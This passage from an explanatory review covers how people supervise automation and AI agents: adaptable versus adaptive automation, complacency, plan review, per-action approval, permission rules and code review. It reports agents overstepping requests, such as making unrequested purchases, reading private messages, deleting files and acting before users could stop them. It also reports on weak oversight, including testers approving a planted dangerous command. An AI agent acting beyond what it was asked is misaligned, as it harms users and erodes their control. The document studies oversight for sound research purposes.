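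A student who chose the highest level and never used the veto would get 90% of the answers right, so working alone was a better choice only for students who could score above 90% by themselves. Students with poor *attentional control*, the ability to focus and shift attention, tended to choose more automation. That seems sensible, but it didn't make free choice the better arrangement. Thropp and colleagues warned engineers that people may not prefer the level of control they need.

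The students who chose their level of automation and those who didn't were in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the result. Adaptable automation should also be most useful when the work varies, but the task stayed much the same for about 80 minutes, so students had little to gain from changing levels.

The level of automation people choose depends on what they believe about the machine and about themselves. In three experiments reported in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), people could decide whether to use automation, and they used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making a warehouse task harder did not change how much they used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a task that involved detecting hostile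 ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four versions. In the third experiment, how heavy people felt their workload was affected their choice.

If people choose in this way, an error in either belief can make them choose badly. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time but thinks they are right 95% of the time, and has an aid that is right 90% of the time. They will work by hand and lose ten percentage points of accuracy, even if they judge the aid perfectly. Showing them their own results might help, though telling them more about the aid would not.

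Giving operators a choice over displays has brought no clear benefit either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, but that letting them choose its level of transparency did not improve their accuracy over a fixed setting.

### When leaving an aid off makes sense

An operator may be right to leave a good aid unused. In Alex Kirlik's 1993 model, engaging an aid takes attention that other tasks also need, so a rational operator will continue by hand if the aid would save less attention than engaging it takes.

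A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the decision works. Let *m* be the seconds of attention that a job takes each minute by hand, and *k* the seconds it takes to supervise the aid for a minute. Let *e* be the attention needed to set up the aid and later take the job back. If the aid can run for *D* minutes before the job changes, using it saves attention only if

(*m* − *k*)*D* > *e*

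Suppose that steering a drone takes 20 seconds of attention a minute by hand and 8 with an autopilot. Setting up the autopilot takes 30 seconds and taking back control takes 12, so *e* is 42 seconds. The autopilot saves 12 seconds a minute, so it has to run for three and a half minutes to break even.

| Time before the job changes | Attention needed by hand | Attention needed with the autopilot |
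|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 60 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 3.5 minutes | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 200 seconds | 122 seconds |

Most of the operator's effort comes at the start, possibly at a bad moment. If something urgent is happening and each second of attention matters twice as much as it will later, the 30 seconds of setup count as 60. The autopilot then has to run for six minutes to make up for the setup. An overloaded operator may therefore be right not to engage the autopilot, even though engaging it ten minutes earlier would have been wise.

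The same reasoning can explain why people seldom switch levels. If another level would save two seconds a minute but switching to it takes ten seconds, switching saves time only if the new level stays suitable for more than five minutes. Operators who aren't sure it will may reasonably keep their current level.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes drone simulations at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that provide some evidence about the time and attention that delegation takes. In one experiment, people took longer to plan routes with a high level of automation because they spent time verifying the suggestions of an imperfect aid. In another, operators used the stick and throttle to shape a drone's future path as a bendable line on a map. This usually took less than a minute, and a comparison with the estimated time needed to fly such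 paths suggested a 90% saving in attention. Designers can thus make delegation worthwhile for shorter jobs by making it quicker to set up, without making the automation more capable.

### The operator's choice or the machine's

In adaptive automation, the machine changes the level, which spares the operator the effort of choosing. Another noise experiment with AutoCAMS compared the two approaches. About twelve people chose their own levels, while the machine changed the level in response to events for a second group and in response to the person's performance for a third. No arrangement clearly led to better performance. People who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the others. They may have felt that the machine was judging them, or found its changes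 hard to anticipate.

Ruff and Calhoun report a direct comparison using several simulated drones. In some trials, participants could change the level of automation for analysing images whenever they liked. In other trials with the same participants, the software changed it according to how well they were doing. When participants set the level themselves, they were slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep people alert to unexpected events, and that managing the level takes time from other work.

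The levels people chose were strongly related to their personality. Very extraverted participants chose the level at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose to give their consent first. Everyone was doing the same job, and nothing in the result shows that extraverts needed less control over it, so the result does not by itself justify letting people have the level they are comfortable with.

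Software can also choose the level badly. In an earlier experiment in the same programme, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun think this was because automation improved performance at high levels, which made the criteria for lowering the level harder to meet. People therefore tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. When the researchers made it easier for the software to lower the level, people stayed more involved, and performance on the image task was still better than with a fixed level.

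It isn't clear that this advantage came from matching the level to people's performance. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared performance-based changes with changes made on a schedule, and found no significant difference in performance between the two groups. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a difference. The level also changed more often in the performance-based group. The researchers recommended a *yoked* experiment, in which each person in one group gets the same changes as a partner in the performance-based group, regardless of their own performance.

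If a change in the level of automation makes operators pay attention regardless of what prompted it, those who use adaptable automation but rarely change the level will seldom get that benefit. They may do better with a machine that changes the level on a timer than with one that lets them choose.

But changes and combinations of levels can also confuse people. In the Air Force simulations, participants assigned jobs to drones and then planned new routes for them. They finished faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. A follow-up experiment found more evidence of *mode errors*, in which someone acts on a mistaken belief about the automation's current setting. This matters for flexible delegation, which allows a different level for every task. However, the researchers set the levels in these experiments, and operators might find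 it easier to remember a combination they chose themselves.

An interface can also help people keep track of who is doing what. *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface* (de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, 2013) describes an interface that combines delegation with adaptive automation for controlling several drones. Operators accurately remembered which roles were theirs and which were the machine's, and their trust in the automation was well calibrated. These results don't show whether people worked better with this interface than with a purely adaptable or purely adaptive system.

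### Handing a task back for a while

A machine can also counter complacency by returning a task to the operator from time to time, whether or not the operator asks for it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that this improved monitoring afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the remedy as well established by experiment. The psychology behind the remedy had lacked a strong theory, and the paper offers a computer model of it.

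Returning an automated task to people could do harm if they then handled it badly. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no lasting harm of this kind. They gave 24 young adults the same mixture of steering, gauge monitoring and fuel management as in the later complacency experiments. Eighteen worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then worked by hand for another ten. The six in the comparison group had no automation and did an unrelated task in the middle ten minutes. Everyone went through the cycle four times.

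People generally did better at the other tasks while one was automated, although this benefit shrank with practice. When the automated task returned to manual control, they did it about as well as before. The break lasted only ten minutes, though, and Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that longer periods of automation might have drawbacks that their experiment could not reveal.

Returning a task to the operator doesn't always restore attention fully, according to early results in the same report on how people monitor automation with constant or varying reliability. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automated gauge monitor to simulate a complete breakdown. People who had worked with constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with varying reliability. By then, the constant-reliability group had been neglecting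 the gauges for well over an hour and a half. A planned return earlier, before the neglect became a habit, might work better than a sudden one at the end.

The main advantage of scheduled returns to manual control over adaptable automation is that they don't depend on operators noticing their own complacency. But they take up the operator's time, so a designer would have to schedule them outside busy periods. An autopilot that handed back the steering during an emergency, for example, would make the emergency worse.

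### Suggestions from the machine, consent from the operator

Gloria Calhoun, who co-wrote the Air Force report, argued in a 2022 review for adaptable rather than adaptive automation. Some evidence supports her. People who set their own levels noticed slightly more changes in the drone simulation and felt more confident in the noise experiment. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) goes further and claims that drivers perform better with adaptable automation than with fully adaptive systems, and accept it more readily. But the gains in the experiments were small, and an operator who picks a level early and never changes it is in practice using static automation.

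That weakness concerns who starts a change, but most of the reported benefits could come from deciding whether the change happens. A system could therefore monitor for signs of overload and suggest a change, then leave the decision to the operator. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested a similar approach with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did several tasks at once in a simulation, and software used a model of their workload to determine when to automate one of the tasks. In some sessions the aviators could choose whether to hand over the task, and in others the software forced the handover.

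When handovers were voluntary, the aviators understood the situation much better as control changed hands. They also relied on the automation more appropriately, by the researchers' measures. This is better evidence that consent helps than the earlier comparisons, because the same software estimated workload in both conditions.

Each aviator also worked with two displays, one of which showed what the automation was doing and why. This transparent display increased workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. The best combination was voluntary handovers with the plainer display, and the worst was forced handovers with the transparent one. Tatasciore and colleagues, by contrast, found that transparency helped people use automation accurately, but a person weighing one recommendation has time to read an explanation, whereas the aviators had several other tasks to do. Vogl and colleagues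 recommend showing explanations on request or only in certain phases of a flight.

*Teaming with Technology*, which summarises a range of studies, gives similar advice about control. It concludes that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. Trust is healthier when the machine responds to events or the person's state, makes its changes visible and lets the person override them quickly. Changes based on performance are riskier if they are badly timed or hard to understand.

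People who choose to use automation could still become complacent. Vogl and colleagues counted it as an improvement that aviators who handed over tasks voluntarily spent less time watching those tasks. Watching less is efficient while the automation works, but in the experiment by Sauer's group, a fully reliable system made people complacent even though they had chosen its level of automation themselves.

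## Delegating multi-step work to AI agents

The aviators in Vogl's experiment could delegate one particular task, whereas someone using an *AI agent* can delegate almost any task they can describe. The operator types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a morning flight to Amsterdam. A language model then plans the job, carries it out using software tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and reads the results of each step before choosing the next.

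Delegating work to an agent resembles calling a play, but designers write and test a play beforehand, while an agent makes a new plan each time. The agent's tools and permissions limit what it can do, but it isn't restricted to a fixed set of plans. An operator choosing from a menu of plays can see when none of them suits the job. An agent will usually attempt whatever the operator asks, so a job it can't do well may look at first like any other.

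The operator can check the plan before work starts, requests for permission during the work, and the finished result. Checking the result can't replace checking the actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which is about software developers, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent could write a correct program but delete an unrelated folder while doing so.

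### Reviewing the plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people do better when they can edit an agent's plan and oversee its execution. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, including changing currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried it out one step at a time. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's.

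About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it. Within each half, some could approve or correct each action, while others had to accept whatever the agent did. All six plans looked orderly, but three were flawed. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step, and the agent skipped the second because it could perform only one action per step.

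The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. All four groups scored 50% or 51%, and trusting every original plan would also have scored 50%. In the group that could change nothing, participants distrusted 14% of the flawed plans on average and 13% of the correct ones, so they could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

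However, this measure is based on the quality of the plan, which doesn't always determine the outcome. One flawed plan, for paying a credit card bill, led to a correct result 78% of the time when the agent ran it unaided, so trusting it was often reasonable. The plan for a trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent carried it out correctly only 6% of the time because it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who reviews only the plan will miss such errors.

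| Correct results | No involvement | Editing the plan | Overseeing execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six jobs | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few currency plans but spoiled some good alarm plans. Overseeing execution helped with the trip, where the mistake came later. Overall, no group did reliably better than the others. Getting involved took more effort and left people less confident.

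The experiment is only a partial test of flexible delegation, because participants corrected a plan that the agent had written and couldn't return to it once execution had started. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", much like the pilots who accepted a complete route around the storms. The strict rules for writing steps may also have caused some of the bad edits. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, but editors would then have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse.

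### Approving each action

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent asked by default before running commands or changing files, and that users eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated classifier would make most of these decisions on several paid plans, and reported an experiment supporting the change.

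In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

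Complacency would explain this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't risking their own work, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product.

The comparison with the classifier counts only harmful commands that were missed, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in this experiment.

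Its counts give a rough estimate of how much a person would add as a second check. Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed (about 5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%), so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

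Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The rejection rate isn't proof of careful review either, because rejecting a plan may just be a convenient way to ask for something different.

More attention can't help when an approval request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these reports, and the request was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not which files it will change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)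 suggests that requests should also show whether the user can undo an action.

### Rules set in advance

People who tire of answering an agent's requests could decide some of them beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this by having 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

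One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had selected which actions needed approval. People in a third group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
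| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. People who were asked to approve every action approved only 40% of the unrequested ones.

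The broad categories may explain why so many chose "ask". The category for spending money covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they didn't, so "never" would have blocked part of the job. A narrower rule, such as allowing spending only on the ride, would have fitted better. But the broad categories don't explain why people then approved more. They may have felt their rules had already protected them, though Yan did not test this.

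Assignment to the groups was not fully random either, because everyone recruited late in the study went into the group with its own rules. And approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

In Yan's study, people who had to review every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers caught under 14% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but part of the gap may be because bad actions were rarer in Anthropic's test. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study went beyond the request, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

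### When to check

An operator can also let the agent work and check on it from time to time. In preliminary interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people said they usually discovered errors at the end and then read through the agent's whole history. They wanted checkpoints along the way, but not at every step. One said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

How far apart the checkpoints should be depends on the cost of checking and the cost of redoing work. The earlier formula for checking an aid works here too, with steps in place of hours. Suppose, for illustration, that each step goes wrong with a small probability *p*, and that an error spoils every step after it until the next check. If a check costs *c* and redoing a step costs *s*, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

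√(2*c*/(*ps*))

If a check takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes 60 seconds, and 2% of steps go wrong, the operator should check about every seven steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, checking every 14 steps is enough.

The formula fails for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file. These need a check beforehand, however reliable the agent is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents, and in 60 of them the problem was visible but the user had no real chance to stop it, because the agent acted too quickly or didn't pause for approval.

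Better displays may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for following agents that operate a computer. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully better at judging whether the agent had succeeded. The extra confidence could do harm if it leads people to check less later.

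People may also not realise that they are checking less. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people in which users could describe having relaxed their oversight but might not notice it as it happened. An operator who checks more closely only after noticing their own inattention may therefore never do so.

### Reviewing finished code

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging. Agents now write many of these. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The code was randomly labeled as the work of someone with a junior or senior title, who had or had not used AI. The author's title biased reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not, so a label alone may not prompt people to check AI-written code more carefully.

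*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of pull requests from humans fell over the same period, and the agents' requests did not get smaller. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation.

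They may be right, but reviewers could also have learned which changes need comments, or developers could have learned which jobs to give to agents. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many faults the reviewers missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue in this kind of review.

Other counts give mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though they merged faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted requests less often than others, by a median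 of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents that took place before automatic approval became the default. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

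Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would be sensible if users notice problems in time. Complacent users would also approve more actions automatically, but it's harder to see why they would interrupt more often.

Neither figure shows whether checking got better or worse. An interruption may mean that the user spotted an error or only that they changed their mind, and nobody counted the errors that users missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier, or may use the agent for different work. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may be people changing the setting to suit their preferences.

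### More pull requests and less human review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

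| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages don't reflect the increase in volume. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with human review rose from 89 to about 211, so people were reviewing more code in total. But the number without any human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

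The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that quality held up. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it would also stay high if they became more lenient. People reverse a change only when they notice a problem and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Hao He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out slower damage.

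The fall in human review doesn't show that checking became worse either, because nobody measured how much checking the code needed. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, and someone who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully. AI-labelled requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. A better test would have experts count the serious faults in random samples of code merged before and after the change, without knowing which was which.

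### New proposals for structured delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for handing work to agents more carefully. In this framework, delegation includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and ways to establish trust. Miller's account of delegation covers much of this. The main difference is that an agent can delegate to other agents or to people, so an instruction may be passed on many times.

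That makes unspoken rules harder to preserve. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a limit set by the operator. After five handovers, the chance that the limit is still in place is only about 77%. Software that enforced the limit at every step would be safer than a sentence in the instructions, but the operator would have to think of the limit first.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers should set an agent's autonomy deliberately rather than let it rise automatically with the agent's abilities. In flexible delegation, the operator makes this choice instead. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that reuses a user's approval only within set bounds, and reports how 16 people rated it.

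Researchers have tested some parts of these proposals on people, but not the whole arrangement.

| Part of delegation | Older method | Method with agents | Test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | A task tree written by designers | A plan written by the agent, which the user can edit | No reliable gain overall among 248 people |
| Authority | A level for each task | "Allow", "ask" or "never" rules | Less protection than approving every action, among 113 people |
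| Limits | Things to avoid or include | Approvals that apply only within set bounds | Ratings from 16 people |
| Monitoring | Reports of departures from the plan | A clearer view of the agent's work | Faster error-finding but no meaningful gain in accuracy |
| Responsibility | Stays with the supervisor | Passes along a chain of agents and people | None in these experiments |

### What carries over from the simulators

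The simulator studies predict the pattern in Anthropic's experiment fairly well. People who have approved a long run of harmless requests are poorly prepared for a dangerous one, just as operators of a reliable monitor miss its rare failures. The results with plans also fit the earlier finding that wrong advice is dangerous when it looks complete. But the simulator studies can't be used to estimate error rates with agents, because those rates depend heavily on how often an agent fails and what the user can see.

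Measuring complacency is also harder with agents. In AutoCAMS, researchers could list every reading that someone needed to check to verify a diagnosis. No such list exists for a thousand lines of new code, so it's often unclear what a full check would involve, and even less clear how much checking is worthwhile.

What people learn about an agent's reliability may not last either. Students in the AutoCAMS experiments learned which function of an aid was unreliable because the functions were separate and stayed the same. An agent can do well on one request and badly on another that looks similar. Its maker can also replace the underlying model at any time, so good experience with an earlier version is only limited evidence about the current one.

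Mistakes in code are often easier to undo than mistakes at sea. A team that keeps old versions can restore them, so it can check the agent's work later and less often, as long as the agent's changes haven't yet reached customers or other systems.

The benefits of plays are the least certain to carry over to AI agents. In the NASA drone study, plays probably helped because designers had matched them to the participants' jobs, but no one has done this for a plan an agent has just made. A company could give its agents tested plans for common jobs and let users write free-form instructions for the rest. None of these experiments compared that arrangement with free-form instructions alone.
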